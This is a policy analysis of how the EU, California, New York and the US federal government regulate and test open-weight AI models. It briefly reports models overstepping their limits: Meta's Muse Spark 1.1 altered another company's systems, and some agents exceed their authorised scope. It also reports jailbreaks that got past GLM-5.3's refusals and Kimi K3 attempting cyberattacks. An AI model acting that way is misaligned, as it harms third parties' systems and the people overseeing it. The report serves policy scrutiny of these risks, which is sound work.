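A second method estimates training compute by multiplying the number of parameters active at each step by the number of training tokens, and then by six. Mistral (2026) gives 52 billion active parameters out of 1.05 trillion in total, so the model would reach 10^25 operations with about 32 trillion tokens. That is plausible for a model of this size, since Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3, but without Mistral's own token count the calculation can't show whether the model reached 10^25.

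The compute presumption therefore probably applies, but the model's legal status is unknown. Mistral's documents do not show how the model is classified, according to news.at. Mistral could have notified the Commission and accepted the full duties, or argued that its model was not among the most advanced. It would have some evidence for that argument. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 38 on a general index of ability, behind at least five Chinese open-weight models, the best of which scored 46.

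Its hacking results would weaken the argument. The preview scored 82% on a benchmark of complete cybersecurity tasks, the highest in the comparison. Some of its lead over closed models is misleading, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 declined some of the tasks and scored 0% and 1%. But it also beat several Chinese open-weight models that did attempt the tasks, which is a good reason for the Commission to look beyond general benchmarks.

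Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious hacking requests but admits that it could make real attacks easier. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* quotes Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, as saying that "it's impossible to contain access" once the model is out. Under the Code, Mistral would have to show that the risk is acceptable after an attacker has removed the refusals, and the 96.6% figure is not evidence of that.

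### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models that take more than 10^26 calculations to train, ten times the EU's threshold, and counts later fine-tuning toward that total. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law does not exempt open weights. It defines "deploying" a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights brings the same obligations as launching a service.

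SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, then follow it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law doesn't require a particular test, a passing score or an outside audit. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

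The framework required by SB 53 has to cover the security of "unreleased" weights, so the law does not treat deliberate publication as a security failure. SB 53 also excludes harm from information that the public could already find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. An open-weight developer can therefore cite a textbook, but not an earlier open-weight model, to show that its release added nothing. This rules out one way of using each release to justify the next.

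New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than California's SB 53, because it would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have covered some models distilled from frontier models using far less computing power than the originals needed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53. The amended act has the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident.

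Applying the thresholds to three open-weight models shows how much the factor of ten matters. The figure for Kimi K3 is based on the 104 billion active parameters that Tom's Hardware lists.

| Model | Rough training compute | EU threshold (10^25) | State threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | At most 0.76 × 10^25 | Below | Below |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 1.5 × 10^25 | Probably above | Below |
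| Kimi K3 | 10^25 for every 16 trillion training tokens | Probably above | Below, unless it used about 160 trillion tokens |

These estimates leave out some kinds of computing, such as generating practice material for the model, so the true totals may be higher. But Kimi K3's total would have to be several times its likely figure to reach the state threshold. Its results in AISI's simulated attack are a reason for a law aimed at catastrophic cyberattacks to cover it. The state laws leave it out because it took too little computing to train, not because its weights are public.

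### The California bill that failed

California had earlier considered a much stronger law, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test whether a model could cause critical harm, take reasonable care to prevent it, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

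The bill also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Open-weight developers objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. Legislators amended the bill so that the requirement covered only models and modified copies under the developer's control. Open-weight developers could comply with the final text, but it did not require them to be able to shut down copies outside their control, which were the most likely to cause trouble.

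SB 1047's rules on modified versions, or "derivatives", were harder on open-weight developers. A modifier would have become responsible for a new model only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations. Below that, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk. For a model just above the bill's threshold, this limit is close to the EU's one-third rule. The consequences differed, because SB 1047 would have let the state sue over harm, and an open-weight developer would have had to defend the precautions it took against changes made by strangers.

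Newsom's main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The criticism was fair, and gpt-oss later provided some evidence for it. But SB 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations and adds a revenue test, so its heavier duties exclude even more of the models he was worried about.

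### Enforcement and the pace of releases

As of December 2026, no penalty against an open-weight developer under these laws appears to be public, but the laws are too new for this to prove much. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and providers have until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance. New York's act had not yet taken effect. California's had been in force for almost a year, but probably applied to few open-weight models, if any.

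Outsiders also have little evidence for judging compliance. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, ranked Mistral last of nine companies on how they manage AI risks, according to La Gazette France's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. Mistral replied that it complied with the AI Act and that the criteria were designed for closed models and penalised open-weight ones. Its complaint about the criteria is weak, because Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek also publish weights and all ranked higher. But Mistral had not answered the institute's questionnaire, so its low score may partly reflect missing information. Its claim of compliance may be true, but the public can't check it without knowing how the Commission has classified its models or what the tests found.

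Özcan and colleagues warned in 2025 that the AI Act could become a two-tier system, in which closed models face rigorous scrutiny while equally capable open-weight models get little. Nothing in the Act's text would cause this, but it could still happen if the Commission examined the large American services closely and had more trouble getting evidence from developers in China whose models Europeans download.

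There is no good measurement of whether these laws have slowed open releases. Mistral published its weights 23 days after the preview, two days later than planned. It was still training the model and using testers' feedback to improve it during that time, so it would be wrong to count those weeks as a legal delay. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro six days after Mistral's release, which suggests the EU's rules have not stopped developers from publishing strong models.

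Public releases can't show how many models companies kept private because of the rules. A better study would count the open-weight models released before and after August 2025 that were trained with more and with less than 10^25 calculations, and compare the dates on which each model became available in Europe and elsewhere. If developers began to cluster just below the threshold or to exclude European users in their licences, that would be evidence that the law affected releases. The study would not yet show much about California or New York, where very few open-weight models are large enough for the laws to cover.

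## The American federal testing programme of 2026 and its open-weight exemption

No federal law requires an American developer to test a frontier model before release. The government instead has a voluntary programme, which President Trump ordered in June 2026, for testing how well advanced models can hack. In August officials told AI companies that the programme would exclude open-weight models, but within days officials were reportedly preparing to include the most capable ones.

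### Earlier federal policy

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on communications technology, studied open weights for the Biden administration. In July 2024 it advised against restricting them for the time being, but said the government should monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

The Trump administration has also declined to restrict open weights, but it gave up one means of monitoring AI risks by cancelling an earlier requirement that developers share safety test results with the government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted open models and called on developers to make them freely available for anyone in the world to download and modify, The Jerusalem Post reported. The plan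 also asked the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.

### The June executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary framework and a classified benchmark that measures models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

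Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to share the model with those partners, which may be well before its public release. If the public release followed three weeks later, it would come 51 days after the government's access began. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, notes that a rejected draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days.

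The order never mentions open weights. It covers models based on their hacking ability, so a sufficiently capable model could be covered whether or not its developer intended to publish the weights. The framework later added the exemption, which officials could apparently remove without a new order.

The benchmark leaves out biology. A model that was mediocre at hacking but exceptional at virology would not be covered, even though regulators have more reason to be cautious about biology than about hacking.

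The order also bars reading its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or distributing models. But this limits only what officials can do under those provisions, and another clause preserves the powers departments already have under other laws.

### Why companies may feel bound to take part

The government used one of those other powers, export controls, ten days after Trump signed the order. The controls led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June, and the government lifted them on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the administration had already banned the company from Pentagon contracts in February. Neither account connects these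 measures to the testing programme, whose framework did not exist yet. Still, any company deciding whether to volunteer would know that the government could interrupt its sales.

MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" for this reason, though he gives no example of officials threatening a company that refused. A source familiar with the discussions gave a milder explanation in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that companies want to be in the government's "good graces". The Next Web argues that the secret thresholds and the 30-day preview together create, in practice, a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge.

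Companies may also be thinking about future rules. The law firm Skadden thinks the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight (*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, 2026). A developer that takes part now may have more influence over any later rules.

### The exemption and its reported reversal

On 3 August the White House said officials had finished the framework by the deadline. It did not release the document, the test measures or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

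Officials described the framework to AI companies at a closed meeting the next day. People briefed on it told Axios that a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework did not clearly define either of the last two conditions. It stated that nothing in it should restrict open models after release.

Those sources also said that a model under review would stay in a high-security environment, that few employees would have access to it, and that detailed logs would record who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. Testing a nearly finished version would make the results more relevant to the released model, but leave less time to fix serious problems.

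*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who confirmed the exemption. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times also cites unnamed people. Their agreement makes the exemption quite credible, but the reports may rely on a few people who attended the same meeting.

The exemption was provisional from the start. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials also told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models. On 12 August the technology magazine WIRED reported that the White House was preparing to add them. According to PYMNTS's summary of that report, open models could join the programme once they reached frontier-level capabilities.

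The White House does not appear to have announced the change by early December 2026. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the administration's separate safety accord, but the commitments CNA reported from that meeting do not mention open weights. Officials could have changed the framework without telling the public, so it is unknown whether the exemption still applies.

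Even if officials made the change, its effect would depend on what "frontier-level" means. Suppose the NSA set a fixed threshold of 20 steps in AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Kimi K3, which averaged 17, would fall short, but a slightly better successor would qualify for testing. If "frontier-level" instead meant matching the best closed models, which averaged 28.5 steps in July, an open-weight model could average 25 and remain exempt. Open-weight models might then stay outside the programme for as long as they trailed closed ones, however dangerous they became.

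### American and Chinese models

Reports differ on whose models officials meant to exempt. The Straits Times emphasised that Chinese open-weight models would escape testing, while PYMNTS described the exemption as applying to American ones. Both descriptions fit a framework that covers only closed-source models, which would exempt open-weight models from either country.

The exemption makes much less difference to Chinese developers, because they were very unlikely to volunteer unreleased models for review by American security agencies. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". The administration has considered separate measures for Chinese models, such as making American companies that host them accept liability for security breaches.

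Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI, all American developers of open-weight models, might have taken part without the exemption. But Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems anyway, so in August the exemption may have kept only one or two American models out of testing, if any. It would matter more if an American company released an open-weight model nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

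### Reasons for the exemption

The administration has not published a full explanation of the exemption, but officials' statements suggest that they wanted to encourage American open models. In August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a cybersecurity conference that the administration was interested in supporting American open-source AI, which had a "tremendous role" to play, The Straits Times reported. He also said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its own process. That objection to rigid rules applies to every kind of model, so it does not explain why a voluntary test should cover only closed ones.

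Competition with China probably mattered too. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the popularity of Chinese open models made the administration want more American ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that officials seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models.

MacCarthy also gives some of the credit to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks it "overshot its mark" by helping to free open models from safety review as well. Mitchell reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet members the week before the companies' briefing. The timing suggests a connection, but it does not show that Huang asked for the exemption or that the meetings produced it.

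Another possible reason for the exemption is that open-weight models were less capable than the leading closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted. But a capability threshold would already exclude weaker models, so a separate exemption for open weights would affect only models capable enough to meet the threshold.

### Objections to the exemption

MacCarthy argues that publishing a model's weights is a separate business decision and should not excuse a company from reducing the model's risks. His example is Meta's Muse Spark. The plan to publish the weights of version 1.2 would have exempted that version from federal review, even though it could have the same fault as the closed version 1.1, which had altered another company's systems.

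The comparison is persuasive about the principle, but the federal programme might not have found the problem in either model. Meta opened Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers on 9 July, before officials had finished the framework. The order also calls for a test of hacking ability, which would not necessarily reveal whether a model attacks strangers' computers without being asked, and finding that fault would take a test of the model's behaviour.

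Meta has since accepted commitments that address such accidents more directly. As a signatory of the administration's accord, it agreed to announce by the end of 2026 a process for ensuring that its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA. The signatories also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. The commitments, as CNA reports them, do not distinguish between open-weight and closed models. However, the accord is voluntary, and an internal process at Meta would not give the public independent evidence about Muse Spark 1.2 or any other model.

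Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that the exemption could also give Chinese open-source developers a "boost, which is probably not what they want". But adding open models to a voluntary programme would not fix this, because Chinese developers could still decline to take part. The burden of testing would instead fall on American open-weight developers.

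MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States. He thinks this would also give American negotiators more leverage in safety talks with China, and that the exemption gives up an incentive for China to cooperate. His proposal would need binding rules, because companies can refuse the federal tests. Weights that are already public would also be hard to restrict.

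The exemption may also deprive defenders of early access. The June order would let trusted partners use a new model before its general release to find and fix weaknesses. This could be especially valuable for an open-weight model, because attackers can run it without safeguards as soon as it is public. Supporters of the exemption could reply that the capability lag already gives defenders several months with a better closed model, but that does little to help a hospital that cannot get access to one.

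### Judging a secret, voluntary programme

Outsiders cannot tell whether the programme works for the closed models it covers. If a company submits a model and releases it three weeks later, the testers may have found nothing, the company may have fixed a problem they found, or it may have released the model despite a bad result, which nothing in the order would prevent. A year without a serious attack would not show that the reviews had helped either, since outsiders could not compare the models that went through the programme with those that did not.

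The government has good reason to keep the exact hacking tasks secret, because developers could train on them and attackers could learn what interests the NSA. But Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Even companies cannot easily predict the programme's effects. Theresa Payton, a White House chief information officer under President George W. Bush, said nobody had a great understanding of what would get a model into trouble.

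The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, will see the programme's details. Several of them, including Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have published open-weight models, so the secrecy disadvantages only some open-weight developers.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a freedom-of-information request for the framework. He argues that the agencies running it cannot claim executive privilege, a president's right to keep some internal communications secret. The government could also, without revealing any test questions, publish quarterly figures on how many models developers submitted, how many the NSA designated as covered, how long the reviews took and how many of the models had open weights. Readers could tell from these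 figures whether the exemption had ended, though not whether the tests were good.

### The federal testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could provide some of the public evidence that the classified programme lacks. In July 2026 it published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its findings, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026).

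The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director.

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. Its whole budget would pay for five thorough tests of open-weight models at the $2 million each estimated earlier, leaving nothing for closed models, cheaper benchmarks or research into better methods. The centre can do much more testing if it keeps to benchmarks and jailbreak attempts, but that would leave out worst-case fine-tuning.

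The centre's testing is limited by the available methods as well as by money. Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 work on marginal risk, told the Associated Press that there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods might check only whether an agent had booked the right flight. A tester would have to examine every step to notice a serious mistake along the way.

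Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either could happen, and outsiders could better judge which had if the centre resumed publishing, especially results that embarrassed the administration or a large American company.

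The halt in publishing probably matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones. The federal programme reportedly exempts open-weight models from testing before release, so CAISI's published assessments were the main federal source of public evidence about them. CAISI can still test any weights it can download, without the developer's permission. But if it keeps the results private, a bank or hospital choosing an open-weight model will have to depend on the developer, private evaluators or foreign governments for evidence.

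### The Senate draft

In September 2026 three senators were negotiating a bill that would replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the committee overseeing the Commerce Department; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised the terms from a Reuters report. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

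The draft would also override state AI laws. Cruz said the negotiations concerned catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, so the bill could cover dangers that the June order leaves out. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts who would verify and test their models. The senators had not settled who would run the tests or how much power the government would have.

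The published accounts of the draft describe no special treatment for open weights. The draft would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had them. All three mainly sell closed models. An open-weight model that became equally capable would presumably come under the same rule, but the senators had not published the text, so nobody could confirm this. They could also have added an exemption like the one in the White House framework during negotiations.

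On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. The next day, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, she reported disputes over how far it should go. In mid-October, The News International reported that the draft was still under discussion, alongside the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Anthropic was circulating its own narrower bill. By then Congress was out of session until after the November elections.

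Democrats won majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the form of their AI legislation was still unclear on 1 December. The Senate draft does not appear to have been formally introduced, let alone become law. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's agenda, and any bill the old Congress has not passed will have to start again. The plan to override state laws may be especially hard to keep, because Democrats have resisted similar proposals.

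If the next Congress returns to the idea, it will need to decide whether "release" includes publishing weights, as it does in California's law. It will also need to give the government time to act before publication. A court order issued the day after an open-weight release could make the developer remove its own copy, but it would not prevent the first downloads.

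## What can be done when an open model fails a test

If an open-weight model scores far above a regulator's limit on hacking before its weights are released, the developer can withhold them. Once people have downloaded the weights, officials can make the model harder to find, rent and sell, but they cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. For Chinese models, American officials are usually limited to these measures.

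### Before the weights are public

A developer whose model fails has four main options. The right one depends partly on which test the model failed.

| Response | Where it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Defenders need time to fix flaws that the model could exploit | The model is just as dangerous when the delay ends |
| Retrain | The model cheats or leaves its authorised scope in ordinary use | Attackers can easily reverse training that only adds refusals |
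| Publish a weaker version | A smaller or filtered model stays below the limit | Somebody may be able to train it back up |
| Offer only a hosted service | The model has dangerous skills, but monitoring and bans work | People who need the weights themselves get nothing |

Anthropic combined two of these responses for a closed model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that the company first gave access only to trusted organisations, then developed a less capable version for the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, reports that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software during the restricted period. An open-weight developer could give defenders the same kind of early access before deciding whether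 to publish the weights.

Releasing a weaker version needs care, because others may be able to train it into a stronger one. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to further training, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. So when Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it gave everyone the starting point for a model like GLM-5.3, although few had the methods and computing power to build one. A weaker version that is much smaller or never learned the dangerous material is safer than one that only lacks the last round of training.

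Offering a model only as a hosted service suits some companies better than others. Alibaba did this with the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6, and Webster thinks the most likely reason was commercial, since Alibaba has a large cloud business that can sell access. It resumed publishing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8. Chinese start-ups have fewer chips and struggle to serve many users while training their next model, so a rule that let them sell only hosted access would hurt them more.

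### Staged release

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service and publishes the weights later, after seeing how people use the model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way. The service opened on 16 July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI published their test results on 23 July, and Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

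The eleven days were long enough for the two institutes to measure Kimi K3's hacking skills and learn that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rested on a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. UK AISI planned to run its usual, more thorough tests once the weights were public, when the results could no longer affect the release.

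Z.ai instead let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 during the two-week delay, in what the company called "controlled settings", according to a press article reposted by TraeAI. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions on users. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

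The two weeks were also meant for strengthening the model's security, but its refusals were still weak afterwards. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But the security firm Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's offensive tasks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

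Hosting the model before releasing its weights can show which jailbreaks work, what ordinary users accidentally break, and how often an agent exceeds its authorised scope. It is much less informative about deliberate misuse. A criminal who knows the weights will soon be available has little reason to test an attack on a service that keeps records. Users also can't retrain the hosted model unless the developer lets them, so their experience doesn't show what a modified copy could do. To find out, the developer has to do the retraining itself or give outside testers private access to the weights.

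The interval before the weights are published can protect the public only if a bad test result can cancel their publication. Moonshot had announced the release date for its weights before the institutes finished testing, and it published them four days after hearing that the safeguards had not worked. A regulator using staged release as a test would have to make publication depend on the results.

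### Points of control after publication

After the weights are released, officials can still put pressure on three kinds of business. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files. Hosting companies, which run models on their own machines and sell access, can stop offering the model. Companies that use the model in their products can replace it.

A site can fairly easily remove exact copies of the published files by computing a short fingerprint of each file and blocking any upload that matches. But changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so the check misses fine-tuned and compressed copies. A report from the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) points out that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A site could instead check how similar models' behavior or weights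 are, but it would make mistakes and have to hear appeals.

Hosting companies are easier to find, and some have contracts with the developer. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot wants these agreements for commercial reasons, but they also give it a list of large hosts to contact if someone discovers a serious fault. Z.ai has no such list for GLM-5.3, because the MIT licence lets anyone host the model without asking permission.

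Officials also need legal authority. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model in the EU market. Cheung and Wang argue that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule from January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it did not cover published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. The US government did use export controls against two closed Anthropic models in June 2026, so it has some power to act, but it can control a company selling a service much more easily than a file that anyone can copy.

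### Whom a ban would stop

MacCarthy thinks that safety reviews have no force unless the government can ban models that fail them. He opposes banning open-weight models as a category, but argues that a ban on an individual model that has failed could be enforced. An attacker would have to get the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. He compares the ban to laws against guns and child sexual abuse images, which reduce harm although some people break them.

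Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, disagrees in a passage that MacCarthy quotes: "Once weights are published, they are shared globally in minutes." He expects an American ban to stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while attackers abroad download the model anyway. Amodei objects to a different policy, a ban on American companies using Chinese models, on the grounds that attackers are seldom legitimate businesses.

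Each argument is right about some of the people who might use the model.

| User | Ban on business use | Removal from American sites and hosts | Weights never published |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company | Stops nearly all open use | Stops most new use; existing copies still run | Stops use unless the developer sells access |
| Criminal with little skill | No direct effect | Removes the easiest ways to get the model | Leaves only hosted access, with monitoring |
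| Skilled criminal group | No direct effect | Adds cost and some risk of discovery | Leaves theft, jailbreaks or another model |
| Foreign state | No effect | Almost no effect | Leaves theft or the state's own models |

The third row is the most disputed, and the cost of hardware helps to settle it. If somebody compresses each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters to half a byte, the weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Allowing for working memory, assume 24 chips at $2 an hour each:

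24 × $2 × 24 hours × 7 days ≈ $8,100 a week

Few criminals own 24 such chips, so MacCarthy is right that many would have to rent them. But a ransomware gang could afford the rent, and 24 chips is an ordinary order for a cloud company. The company usually sees who is paying and how much computing they use, but not which model they run. A gang could also rent from a company outside the United States. Criminals could run smaller models without renting, since gpt-oss-120b fits on one 80-gigabyte chip.

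A ban would work much better against services that advertise the model by name, because their operators know which model they are running. Criminals without the skill to set up 24 chips depend on such services. The committees' report describes break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker reached DeepSeek through a hosted service, the company running it could have closed the account, but nobody could have shut off a downloaded copy.

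MacCarthy's comparison with guns is also stronger for some dangers than for others. A law that keeps most people from getting a dangerous model reduces harm when the harm grows with the number of users, as with fraud and routine hacking. It gives much less protection against a pandemic, because one skilled person with one copy of the model could be enough to start one. To guard against biological threats, a government would need to stop the dangerous weights from being published at all.

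States are the least affected, because a foreign intelligence service has its own computers and can save a copy of the weights on the first day. Anthropic's chief executive worries more about a model that an authoritarian government trains in secret and gives only to its army or security services, and no rule about published weights would affect such a model.

A ban would also have side effects. Removing Chinese models from American hosts could hurt defenders such as Hugging Face, which used one to investigate its break-in. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat copies already running on an American company's servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or one hosted in Europe. A ban based on test results would raise the same questions and would have to offer a retest to anyone who claims to have removed the danger.

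### American companies that run Chinese models

By the autumn of 2026, a ban on Chinese models would have disrupted many American businesses that used them. The two House committees spent seven months investigating this use and published their report on 20 November. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers. They help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*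 reports that Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch, because its new owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models.

Three companies are too few to show how common this is, but data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, suggest that it is widespread. Uren (2026) writes that in August 2026, 60% of American usage there went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure may overstate the share across the economy, because companies with direct contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic do not need OpenRouter. But it leaves out companies such as Airbnb that run the models themselves and pay the developer nothing. The committees warn that spending data could greatly understate actual use.

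Price is a major reason. Access to American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, according to the report. The committees also conclude that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. They recommend a national programme to give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to leading American models' answers for training. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would also promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

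The committees also recommend prohibiting Chinese models in federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. An order made public in October had already barred DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies. These bans depend on a model's country of origin, so they would cover a harmless Chinese translation model but miss a dangerous model from France or the United States.

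A test result would be a better basis for deciding whether to drop a model, but only if the test is relevant to how the company uses it. If a Qwen model fails a hacking test, Airbnb has little reason to stop using it for customer support, since its guests are not trying to hack anyone and criminals would still have their own copies. If the model fails a test for hidden backdoors or obeys instructions planted in a customer's message, Airbnb has a strong reason to replace it. The committees say that ordinary evaluations may miss such faults. Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" on this point and says companies should take the same precautions with every model. DoorDash told the committees that it already treats the models' answers as untrusted and checks the integrity of the files.

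### Testing a model published in China

The United States cannot legally require Moonshot or Z.ai to submit a model before publishing it in China, and the White House framework reportedly exempted open weights anyway. American and allied governments have therefore mostly tested Chinese models after release. CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking after its release in November 2025 and found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model. CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, after the weights were public. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October and found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

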